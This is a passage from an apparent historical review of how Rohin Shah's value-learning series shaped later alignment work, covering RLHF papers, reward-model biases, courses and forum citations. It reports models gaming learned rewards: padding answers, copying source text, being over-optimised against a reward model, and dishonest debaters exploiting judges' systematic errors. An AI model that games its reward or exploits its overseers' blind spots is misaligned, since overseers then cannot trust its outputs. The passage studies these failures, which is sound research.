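The weighted vote did best, which is relevant to another reply to the objection. By Carro and colleagues' account, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues found some support for diversity. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while on diverse panels the pattern reversed. But a jury can cancel only the errors that its members don't share, so it offers no protection against a bias that nearly everyone has. Panels of AI judges showed no significant improvement, even when they were larger.

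Neither study traces its ideas to the series. In their reviews of earlier work, Kenton and colleagues connect scalable oversight with the 2018 papers on reward modelling, amplification and debate, while Carro and colleagues begin with the debate paper. The problem Shah called a misspecified mistake model now appears as "judge hacking" or "systematic errors" in a judge. Researchers seem to have rediscovered it through experiments, even though Shah was one of them.

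The problem is milder in this form than in the series. An ambitious value learner with a wrong model of human error would settle on a wrong utility function and maximise it, and there might be nobody able to object. A biased judge spoils the training of one system on some kinds of question, and people who notice can change the rules of the debate, as Kenton and colleagues did. Such corrections depend on the continuing feedback that Shah thought any long-term scheme needed. They are least likely for errors that everyone makes, because people are least likely to notice those.

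## Did papers on learning from human feedback answer the series' arguments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and it helped turn language models into usable assistants. This success only weakly refutes the series' warning against inferring what people want from what they do, because the researchers who developed RLHF wanted much less than a complete utility function. They still needed a mistake model, though, and the one they chose has the weakness that Steinhardt and Evans had warned about.

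### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. After 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, even though nobody had written a reward function for them.

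The same method works on text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a language model that had learned to imitate people's summaries of Reddit posts. They then took three steps:

1. Hired raters compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each summary a number that predicted the raters' choices.
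3. The language model practised writing summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Raters preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate people, the figure was 43%.

The second step needs a rule for turning choices into numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the usual rule is

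P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training sets the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, for example, A's reward ends up one unit above B's. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

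The formula is also the Boltzmann model from IRL, with only two options and β fixed at 1. It therefore assumes that raters want to pick the better answer but sometimes err at random, and that they err less often when the difference is large. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), a paper on personalising robots, defends the model because it allows for inconsistent raters instead of assuming perfect rationality. The model does allow for inconsistency, but only if it is random. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) more cautiously describes the model as a widely used approximation.

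Christiano and colleagues knew that the formula was not quite right about people and adjusted it. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is:

P(rater prefers A) = 0.9 × (the formula above) + 0.05

Suppose a distracted rater picks the worse of two clips that differ by ten units. Under the original formula, the chance of this is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would put heavy pressure on the reward model to change its scores. Under the adjusted formula, the chance is about 1 in 20, and the slip does little harm. The adjusted formula is a mistake model in Shah's sense, written a year before he used the term. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that raters don't care when in a clip something happens, though it notes that a researcher could try to infer people's discounting instead. The assumption makes almost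 no difference in a two-second clip, which is far too short to show Alice's nine days of procrastination.

### How a bias becomes part of the reward

Random rating errors are fairly harmless. If raters are less reliable than the formula assumes and pick an answer that is one unit better only 62% of the time, the reward model estimates the difference as half a unit but still ranks the better answer first.

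A consistent bias is different. Suppose raters judge answers partly by quality and partly by length, and every extra hundred words has the same effect on them as half a unit of quality. Suppose also that the extra words are padding, and that each hundred of them makes the answer 0.2 units worse. Measured against an answer of 100 words:

| Length of answer | True quality | Learned reward | How often raters prefer it to the short answer |
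|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | −0.4 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1,100 words | −2.0 | +3.0 | 95% |

The reward model has ranked the answers in the wrong order, and nothing in the data would show it, because the model predicts the raters' choices as well as possible and would do the same on new comparisons. More raters would not help. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, a single rater picks the longer one 73% of the time, and a majority of three picks it 82% of the time.

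A designer could correct for the bias by subtracting half a unit for every hundred words, but only if she knew it was a bias. People who like long answers would make the same choices, and for them the subtraction would be a mistake. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong's problem of separating a planner from a reward function.

Stiennon and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. Their models learned to write longer summaries than people wrote. After adjusting for length, raters preferred the best model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before. Stiennon and colleagues did not call the raters wrong, since a longer summary covers more and the right trade-off between length and coverage is arbitrary. But their reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than the people it had learned from did. When some raters edited summaries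 to improve them, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

An earlier attempt went more obviously wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Their model learned to copy, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% in its Reddit summaries straight from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They also preferred summaries from a trivial program that copied the first three sentences.

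Copying has an advantage, because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries by their model and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 by a model that had only imitated human summaries. But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred the copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many raters were just checking for copying, which is quick, and so were rewarding something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The reward model could not distinguish ratings based on this shortcut from ratings based on quality.

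The same project also accidentally produced an example of Armstrong's reversed reward function. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, so the model kept writing fluent English while it was trained toward the opposite of what raters wanted. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The cause was a bug rather than a mistaken inference about people, but the case still shows how bad the result can be when a system gets everything right except the sign.

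### Better raters, fresh comparisons and a limit on optimisation

Researchers mostly responded to such failures by selecting and training raters more carefully, without changing the formula. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, the researchers and the raters chose the same summary out of four less than half the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, dismissed the weakest and asked the rest to write down what a summary seemed to mean before reading the post. These raters, choosing between two summaries instead of four, agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another.

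Shah suggested in the series' conclusion that an organisation can train people to supervise an AI system better, and the rater training by Stiennon and colleagues is a good example. Such training works when somebody has a standard to train the raters towards. Stiennon and colleagues point out that setting a standard is fairly straightforward for summaries but much less so for tasks where people disagree about what is good, and that researchers' own labels should probably not be the standard for those tasks.

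Researchers also keep asking people for feedback during training. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. They concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training, because a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour it has seen. This is a narrower version of Shah's point about continuing feedback, and they reached it by experiment more than a year before he published the series.

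The third safeguard is the penalty in the last step of training. The language model maximises

reward − λ × log(its probability of the answer / the starting model's probability of that answer)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under this rule:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the starting model writes the padded 1,100-word answer 1% of the time and the short one otherwise, and the padded answer scores three units more. With λ = 1, the padded answer's share rises to 17%, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 80%. The penalty limits how much a flaw in the reward model can change the model's answers, but doesn't remove the flaw. The penalty belongs to the same family as the quantilizer, one of the remedies Shah had listed.

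When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, the summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, raters liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Like the rewards that Deep RLSP learned for the simulated Cheetah, the reward model was good enough to optimise weakly but not strongly. The experiment can't show how the problem grows with the system's ability.

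### What the main papers cite

| Paper | Year | Aim | Cites the series? | Cites the no-free-lunch theorem? | Cites other forum or blog writing on alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Solve tasks that lack a well-specified reward function | Too early | Too early | No |
| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | Act on one user's intentions for the task at hand | No | Yes | Yes |
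| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Learn tasks that only human judgement defines | No | No | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Train models on something closer to the quality people care about | No | No | No |

Only the 2019 and 2020 papers came out after the series ended, and neither cites it. Both cite the paper on iterated amplification, and Ziegler and colleagues also cite debate and recursive reward modelling. Both papers therefore credit the proposals from 2018 but leave out the arguments against the older programme. A paper on summarising text doesn't need those arguments, which may fully explain the omission.

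The missing citations are very weak evidence of what these researchers had read. Christiano co-wrote both papers and wrote two of the essays that Shah reposted, so at least one person on each team knew the case against goal inference very well.

Leike and colleagues cited informal writing, including a LessWrong post by Garrabrant, an article on the website Arbital and a post from Christiano's blog. The paper presents the theorem as the last of three results. The first is that a system can identify a person's reward function if she is fully rational and the system can choose which tasks to set her. The second is that researchers can relax the assumption of rationality somewhat. The theorem is that identifying the reward function is impossible with no assumption at all.

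Leike and colleagues also describe a problem close to the one in the theorem, but they don't connect the two. People give feedback in odd ways, so a system should learn how to interpret it, but it can't learn this from feedback it can't yet interpret. They would start with well-understood forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and use those to teach the system to interpret other forms. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the familiar forms supply the first normative assumptions. Any bias in how people make comparisons would then carry over into whatever the system learned next.

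Later papers applied the method to general assistants, and their aims sound broader. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant "aligned with human values", by which they meant helpful, honest and harmless. These are standards for an assistant's conduct, and a system can meet them reasonably well without ranking every possible future. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, aims to make models act on the user's intention and cites Leike and colleagues for this aim.

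*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) goes furthest in leaving definitions to raters. Its researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let the raters interpret the words as they saw fit. This avoids writing down human values by hand, which was always an aim of value learning, but it also means that nobody has said what would count as a rater's mistake. The researchers made an exception for honesty, which they did not train for directly because they believed that methods other than pure human feedback would probably work better. This looks like a judgement about where raters are unreliable, though they don't put it that way.

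All these aims fall under narrow value learning as Shah defined it. He had expected narrow methods to be useful, so their success was consistent with his view. Neither he nor Christiano thought that goal inference fails everywhere. In the 2023 discussion that Barnett started, Christiano recalled that by 2017 he had expected RLHF to work pretty well on language models. He added that this expectation had shaped his choice of research and his conversations at OpenAI but had not come through clearly in his public writing.

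That is a recollection from an argument about whose old views had proved correct, and there is little public writing to check it against, but his research in those years fits it. If it is accurate, the person who called goal inference wide open even with unlimited data was also betting on learning from human feedback. The two positions are consistent because they concern different tasks. Learning which of two summaries people prefer is much easier than learning what they would want for a city, and easier still when researchers can ask them again.

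### When the raters are right and the reward is still wrong

Learning from human feedback can go wrong even when raters are unbiased. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the raters choose sensibly, but using the Bradley-Terry formula leads to a wrong interpretation of their choices.

Their opening example is a woman, also called Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a good assistant would look for a healthier kind of ice cream. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell whether eating vegetables is an end for her or a means to health.

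Marklund and colleagues show that this error can be disastrous, though it may sound small and an assistant that rewards useful steps as well as results might even learn faster. Their example is a world with three states, called here ordinary life, packing and a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing is worth −1 and a day of holiday is worth 20. Each ordinary day brings a 1% chance to start packing. After packing, Alice can leave for her holiday or go on packing, and after the holiday she returns to ordinary life.

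Now suppose the assistant has learned the right reward for everything except packing, which it values at +1 because people so often choose to do it.

| Plan | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pack once, then go on holiday | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Pack forever | −1 | 1 |

A system that maximises the learned reward keeps Alice packing forever, which is the worst life available to her. The holiday is far better than packing, but it lasts only a day and is followed by about a hundred ordinary days, while packing can continue indefinitely.

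Their first theorem makes this general for worlds of this shape. Let the value of a state be all the reward Alice can expect from then on, measured against her long-run average. Suppose the learned reward is a blend, apart from its scale and starting point:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

Here w is the degree of confusion between ends and means. However small w is, maximising the learned reward gives Alice −1 a day if the holiday is good enough and the chance to start packing is rare enough.

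The second theorem shows where the confusion comes from. Suppose a rater prefers a clip of Alice packing to one of her sitting at home because of where the packing leads. The Bradley-Terry formula counts only the reward inside the clip, so it attributes the preference to the packing itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters judge single steps in this way, then with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so w is 1. With a 1% chance of packing each day, the disaster then happens whenever the holiday is worth more than about 1.01 units, barely more than the reward lost by packing. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which still causes the failure in this example.

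Christiano and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2017 and saw it as helpful. In some simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. The confusion can therefore help or ruin a system, depending on the task. According to Marklund and colleagues, it is dangerous when the best outcomes are hard to repeat and some merely useful state is easy to stay in. Their first theorem covers only the three-state world, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real reward models. It is an open question how often RLHF on language models meets these conditions.

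The theorem matters for the series because Christiano had defined narrow value learning as learning people's subgoals and instrumental values. These are reasonable to learn, but the theorem shows that maximising them can have terrible results. Steinhardt and Evans had made the same point informally with their example of the 99 boring days. Marklund and colleagues take their evidence from Christiano and colleagues' experiments and their model of choice from a 2024 paper by Marklund and Van Roy. Those sources are enough to explain how they arrived at the theorem, without any influence from the series.

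### Objections to any fixed target

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader, philosophical case. He groups RLHF with IRL, assistance games and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a system on written principles. All of them, he argues, optimise towards a fixed representation of human values, and he combines three old problems to show why that is not enough:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, as David Hume observed. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same.
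- Some values have no common measure, according to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A utility function ranks liberty against equality on one scale, and if Berlin is right no correct scale exists.
- A capable system changes the world for which people wrote its values. An assistant that has to obtain consent might become so trusted that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It would satisfy the old idea of consent, while people would now need a new one.

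Spizzirri's main claim is that the known remedies for each problem rely on something that another problem rules out. For instance, developers could keep several objectives instead of one, but they would still have to weigh those objectives against each other whenever the system acts, and data about choices cannot supply the correct weights.

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the first problem shows that designers must add an assumption about values, but not that every such assumption is bad. The second problem depends on Berlin being right, which many philosophers dispute. Spizzirri also credits Christiano and colleagues with arguing that rich enough data can bridge Hume's gap in practice, but they argued only that comparisons can train a system when nobody has a reward function to give it. He concedes that he has not proved that every fixed specification must fail, and he thinks one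 is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

Spizzirri's conclusion is nevertheless very close to Shah's. He writes that the trouble starts when a specification stops updating, which was also Shah's objection to ambitious value learning in its pure form. Spizzirri argues from Hume, Berlin and the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about what an action leaves unchanged, so he seems more likely to have reached this conclusion independently than to have taken it from Shah. His argument is weaker against RLHF as its developers first described it, with new comparisons throughout training, than against a system that keeps acting and changing its surroundings after people stop giving it feedback.

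## How did doubt about ambitious value learning enter courses and surveys?

Researchers did not need the series to train systems on human feedback. It was more useful to people who taught alignment, because newcomers often assume, as Shah once did, that the task is to find the right utility function. A weekly reading group in Cambridge University's engineering department spent two sessions on the essays in February 2019, within a month of the final essay's publication.

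Garriga Alonso, who ran both sessions, described ambitious value learning as trying to "learn (or write down) all of human values" and give them to an AI system to maximise. Shah's definition covers only learning values, which he offered as the alternative to writing them down. Combining the two makes the agenda look larger and older, and so easier to call "traditional". The rest of the description matches Shah's. Garriga Alonso wrote that this agenda is almost the only option for someone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals, and that researchers "may need to step out of" that way of thinking.

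The second session, the University of Cambridge's *Goals vs Utility Functions*, covered the essays on whether intelligence implies goals. Its announcement also kept Shah's caution, reporting his proposal that "perhaps" people should build agents without long-term goals. That spring's programme, *Engineering Safe AI*, has no session on the third part of the series, about narrow value learning, but the group had already discussed Drexler's AI services in January. It also spent the Wednesdays before and after the first session on machine "theory of mind", or inferring what others believe and want, so its members read the case against inferring values alongside attempts to do something similar.

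In May, Shah answered questions about the essays at the AI Safety Reading Group, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019). The group met weekly on Skype to hear a summary of an article and discuss it.

### One essay at a time

These groups read whole parts of the series, but later courses used single essays from it because they had to cover the entire field in a few weeks. The most influential course began at EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group. As of November 2021, the course's latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Ngo, who had written summaries for Shah's newsletter, designed the curriculum. An early version survives in adapted form as the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, and Ngo's version from the end of 2022 appears as the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*.

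CUEA, the effective altruism group at Columbia University, wrote its own syllabus. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, also wrote one for its strategy discussion groups. Filan (2024) wrote the second version, *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2*.

| Course | Essay from the series | Status | Set alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, about 2021 | Shah, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* | Required, week 2 | Bostrom on why most goals lead an AI system to seek power |
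| EA Cambridge, November 2021 | The same essay | Optional, week 2 | Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI |
| CUEA, about 2022 | Christiano, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Optional, week 3 | Papers on human feedback and amplification |
| Ngo, late 2022 | The same essay | Core, week 4 | Posts on human feedback and AI-written critiques |
| MATS, March 2024 | Shah, *What is ambitious value learning?* | Optional, week 3 | Christiano's definition of alignment |
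| Filan, October 2024 | Christiano, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Core, week 3 | Leike on using AI to help people give feedback |

The adapted list also includes two optional essays from the series, Shah's on coherence arguments and Christiano's on ambitious and narrow value learning. It links to Christiano's essay on his own blog, so students could learn his distinction directly from him rather than through Shah.

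#### The premise about goals

When Ngo made Shah's essay on goal-directed agents optional, a participant from the first round of the course objected that the remaining required readings for that week assumed advanced AI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, the participant had never considered that it might not. AI systems have an objective function, so the participant had assumed that a superintelligent one would reshape the world to satisfy it. The participant had not found Shah's essay very convincing, and had changed their mind because of an essay by Ngo on goals and agency.

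Ngo agreed that students should consider the question, but said it was hard to find a reading because he was not fully satisfied with any essay on the subject. He then replaced the week's last reading with parts of a report by Carlsmith, who explains what kind of goal-directedness would be worrying and gives reasons to expect it.

This is good evidence of how the series' second argument entered teaching. Many newcomers probably held the assumption Shah argued against, and the course led at least one of them to question it. But Ngo treated Shah's essay as one of several ways to raise the question, and not the best one. After the change, a student could learn that goal-directed AI is not a logical necessity without seeing Shah's name in the required reading.

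#### The method and the objection to it

In November 2021, the week called "Learning from humans" presented IRL as one of four techniques, alongside imitation, reward modelling and cooperative IRL, and the core readings included an introduction to IRL. A year later, the core readings no longer included an introduction to IRL, and Christiano's essay, an objection to inferring goals from behaviour, had become core. Cooperative IRL was further reading.

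Ngo explained in a note that IRL might be attractive because it could in principle be used for tasks that people cannot evaluate, which human feedback cannot handle unaided. But he added that the theoretical case for its success on such tasks relies on "implausibly accurate models" of human irrationality. The series made the same objection about models of human mistakes. Ngo applied it only to tasks beyond human judgement, which is sensible because roughly correct models have done well enough on tasks such as recommending routes.

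Teachers seem to have found at least some of these older arguments through Shah's series. Ngo's reading list included Armstrong's essay on how people can be assigned any values as further reading and dated it 2018, the year Shah reposted it, rather than the year Armstrong first published it. Columbia's link to Christiano's essay also leads to the copy in Shah's series.

#### A definition without the argument

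The MATS course of March 2024 is the only one of these that includes Shah's opening essay. The course lists it as an optional three-minute reading under the question "What is alignment?", next to Christiano's definition of alignment and his essay on corrigibility. The suggested discussion questions compare two definitions of alignment and do not mention value learning.

The opening essay was an odd choice if the aim was to pass on Shah's doubts, because it contains very few of them. Shah defines ambitious value learning there as a proposed solution to the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system. He leaves the case against it to later essays. A student who read only this three-minute essay would learn what the proposal was and that it would not be enough for safety in practice, but not why Shah thought it was the wrong aim.

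Filan, who had interviewed Shah about learning human biases, dropped the essay seven months later and made Christiano's essay core reading. He put it in a week on training AI systems whose outputs people cannot evaluate, and asked students how well goal inference would work for training such systems. In that week, Christiano's essay explains why someone might turn to scalable oversight, as the series' argument had in Shah's 2020 survey.

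### How the subject lost its week

By early 2023 the course had moved to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that grew out of EA Cambridge, and no longer included a week on learning from humans. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, the technical weeks now began with reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a suitable reward learns the wrong goal. Two weeks on scalable oversight came next. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* begins with the same units.

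BlueDot's *Template Session Plans* (2024) have a unit on reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, followed by one on scalable oversight. TAISI, a Toronto group that copied BlueDot's curriculum almost unchanged for autumn 2025, uses the same two titles. The more recent course described in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* covers training safer models, interpretability and limiting harm. No unit title in any of these courses mentions value learning. A course can keep a reading after dropping the week named after its subject, as MATS did with Christiano's essay, but these courses no longer taught the inference of human values as a separate topic.

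These choices affect many people. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022. That is several times the number who subscribed to Shah's newsletter.

In these courses, the series' warning is succeeded by one about goal misgeneralisation, in which designers could have the right reward and still get the wrong behaviour. In the series' opening essay, Shah assumed "by fiat" that an AI system maximises a utility function its builders have explicitly given it, and asked whether they could find the right one. Goal misgeneralisation undermines that assumption. It is therefore a reason not to rely entirely on finding the right function, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about human irrationality.

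*AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the current course of MAIA, a student group at MIT, follows this pattern. In the *Week 2* session on outer alignment, students ask how to make AI systems optimise for what people care about instead of an imperfect stand-in, and why better stand-ins "help without fully solving the problem". The session covers the difficulty Shah described, but it still presents alignment as giving the system a target to optimise, a picture he had wanted researchers to question. Shah is on the *Week 3* reading list, but for a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation.

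University computer science courses start from a different tradition. Stanford (2024) had one lecture on reward functions and human preferences and another on "Encoding Human Preferences in AI". In *CS 690S*, a University of Massachusetts course, Niekum (2026) sets out to align AI systems with "human values and desires". Neither phrase implies ambitious value learning, because a system can respect people's values in its work without a function that ranks every possible future. The wording does show that "human values" remained an acceptable aim despite doubts about one version of value learning.

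### A citation that points the other way

Overviews and papers often cite a work only to tell readers where to learn more. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, a December 2021 forum post from a project on how advanced AI might go wrong, links to Shah's opening essay. A link like this shows that people used the essay as a reference for the term "ambitious value learning", but it is weak evidence of whether they agreed with the series.

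*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) is the clearest case of a paper that cites the series without agreeing with it. A footnote in this philosophy paper recommends "Shah (2018)" for an overview of value learning, citing the home page of the whole series. This is accurate, since the series is an overview of the subject. But the short description on that page says that, given the difficulty of ambitious value learning, *Value Learning* will "revisit the arguments for utility functions in the first place", while Petersen thinks value learning seems to be the best hope of getting a superintelligence that does not cause disaster.

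Petersen's main worry also differs from Shah's. He asks how any system could learn a final value, something it wants for its own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learns to value its queen, but only because queens help it win. If feedback led it to revise even the goal of winning, it would have to be judging that goal by some further standard, which would be its real final value.

His solution is to build a complex value out of many simple ones. He illustrates it with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Suppose Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, then

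Harvard = 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67

Columbia = 5 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 9 = 61

With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks one set of weights can be better for a person than another, even if the person does not know which one is better. An AI system could similarly receive many fallible signs of human happiness, such as smiles, laughter, people's own reports and the absence of coercion, with rules for trading them off. It might then have to work out what the signs have in common, and so learn what happiness is.

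The series applies directly to this proposal, because somebody has to decide how far to trust a smile when it conflicts with what a person says, and that decision is a mistake model. Petersen recognises a version of this difficulty, which he calls the recipe problem, and warns that with a superintelligence the first attempt at a recipe is likely to be the last. But he cites neither Armstrong nor Christiano, so he seems to have reached the problem independently, drawing on Aristotle, Hume and Bostrom.

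### Did "difficult" become "impossible"?

In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah said he would argue that it was "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for". He immediately corrected himself, saying he would post other people's essays arguing for that claim or weaker versions of it. Another reader had argued more harshly that anyone who tries to specify how a machine should interpret data about people will get the specification wrong, and that optimisation will then exploit the error. Shah replied that the next four essays made almost exactly these points, so a stronger version of the doubt was available from the start.

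The word "impossible" on the same page is Dai's. He used it when he raised his worry that simulated lives would change a person's values. He and Shah both then suggested possible solutions. Shah proposed starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories, and simulating only what happens to her afterwards. Dai suggested first learning how people want to work out their values, or building an AI system that is very good at philosophical questions and asking it what a person's utility function is.

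None of the courses in the table claimed that ambitious value learning is impossible. Ngo wrote that inferring human values is "likely a hard enough problem" that the techniques students had met so far would not reliably solve it. Filan, summarizing the same essay, wrote that it is "unclear how one could do this with infinite data and compute". Both statements are close to Christiano's own judgement that the problem was wide open.

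Each summary nevertheless differed from Christiano's essay. Christiano wrote about inferring goals from a complete record of what a person would do. Ngo applied his conclusion to a course week on techniques that included RLHF, most of which appeared after the essay. This extension is Ngo's own, but it is reasonable, since a rater's judgements are also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Filan kept the assumption of unlimited data and computation but left out the domains in which Christiano expected goal inference to work. Christiano ends *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by calling that kind of research "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem". Students who read only a summary would think him more pessimistic than he was.

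Ngo taught students a weaker version of Armstrong's argument: that learning rewards from imperfect people "will be difficult", because many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same behaviour, and the simplest combination is not necessarily the most accurate. Armstrong's theorem shows that learning rewards is impossible without some assumption about how people plan. Ngo partly made up for this omission with an exercise asking students to explain why reward learning ever works in practice. Students who worked out that designers add the missing assumption would have understood both the theorem and its limits.

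### What a short course can pass on

Course designers have good reason to compress, because short courses have no room for eighteen essays and their comments. The core readings for Ngo's week on learning from humans took about 70 minutes, plus one full paper, and Christiano's essay was ten of those minutes. Filan cut his core readings for the equivalent week to 26 minutes because many MATS participants had not had time for everything in the earlier version. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) pointed local groups to a version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course in which participants do all the reading inside a two-hour meeting. MAIA also assigns no work outside its meetings.

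Course designers also depend on what other people have written. The organiser of an earlier, unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course concluded that EA Cambridge had succeeded largely because it used existing materials instead of writing its own. Ngo confirmed that he had no time to write much. Relying on existing material favours short essays that make sense alone, which may be why Christiano's lasted longer in these courses than anything by Shah, whose conclusion depends on an argument spread across the whole series.

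When a course compresses an argument, students may learn the conclusion without the assumptions behind it, and then teach it to others. Second-hand teaching does happen. MATS gave its facilitators summaries of the readings, with a warning that they might contain flaws, and Sophia, a student at the University of Virginia, published her own account of a semester spent mostly on Ngo's 2022 curriculum. In *Alignment 201 curriculum*, Ngo warned students on the follow-on course that they "shouldn't assume that there's a consensus" about the usefulness of any research direction.

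Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out an assumption, because a few words are enough to state one. Filan needed only the phrase "with infinite data and compute". Leike and colleagues stated their more hopeful assumption about learning users' intentions in one numbered sentence. They based it on the intuition that most people can understand one another and on machine learning's success with fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. A student who sees that sentence can look for the weak point, which is that nobody can reliably label what a particular person wants, even though people agree about which pictures show cats.

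The courses left out more of the series through their choice of readings than through their wording. The readings for the weeks on learning from people include neither *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, in which Shah listed ways the project might still succeed, nor his essays on narrow value learning. Some of the same ideas appeared elsewhere in the courses. Ngo's further reading in 2022 included a paper by Owain Evans and others on accounting for particular human biases, and he asked students whether cooperative IRL could solve Christiano's problem. Still, a student who did only the core reading would have learned that inferring values is hard, then moved straight to scalable oversight. Shah recommended roughly this path, but the student would have had little chance to judge whether the alternatives deserved more work.

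## Which later research agendas used, disputed or ignored the series?

Under the opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, the forum lists the posts and comments that link to it. The list identifies some of the people who drew on the series when deciding what an AI system should aim at. A copy of the page from March 2025 has 54 entries, of which 40 are separate posts, 12 are comments and two are duplicates.

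| Year | Posts by Shah | Posts by other people | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The number of posts linking to Shah's essay drops sharply after 2019 because Shah himself linked to it in only three posts in 2020 and in none after that. Other people linked to it in three to six posts a year.

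Shah's 17 posts continue or support his own argument. Other people seem to have used the essay mostly for a definition, as in the MATS curriculum and the 2021 post on failure modes. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, named ambitious value learning as one of several existing plans. Turner and the researcher Seth Herd mentioned it as something they would rather not depend on. Some of these posts criticise ambitious value learning, but none criticises Shah's case against it.

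The list covers links to only one of the eighteen essays, from forum posts and not papers. It also misses people who used the idea without linking to that essay. For example, it omits Charlie Steiner's post comparing his whole research agenda to "ambitious value learning".

### Aims that require less knowledge of people's values

In November 2020 Turner proposed judging an AI system by what happens to people's ability to get what they want when they switch it on. He called a system non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

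what people can achieve for P with the system on ≥ what they can achieve for P with it off

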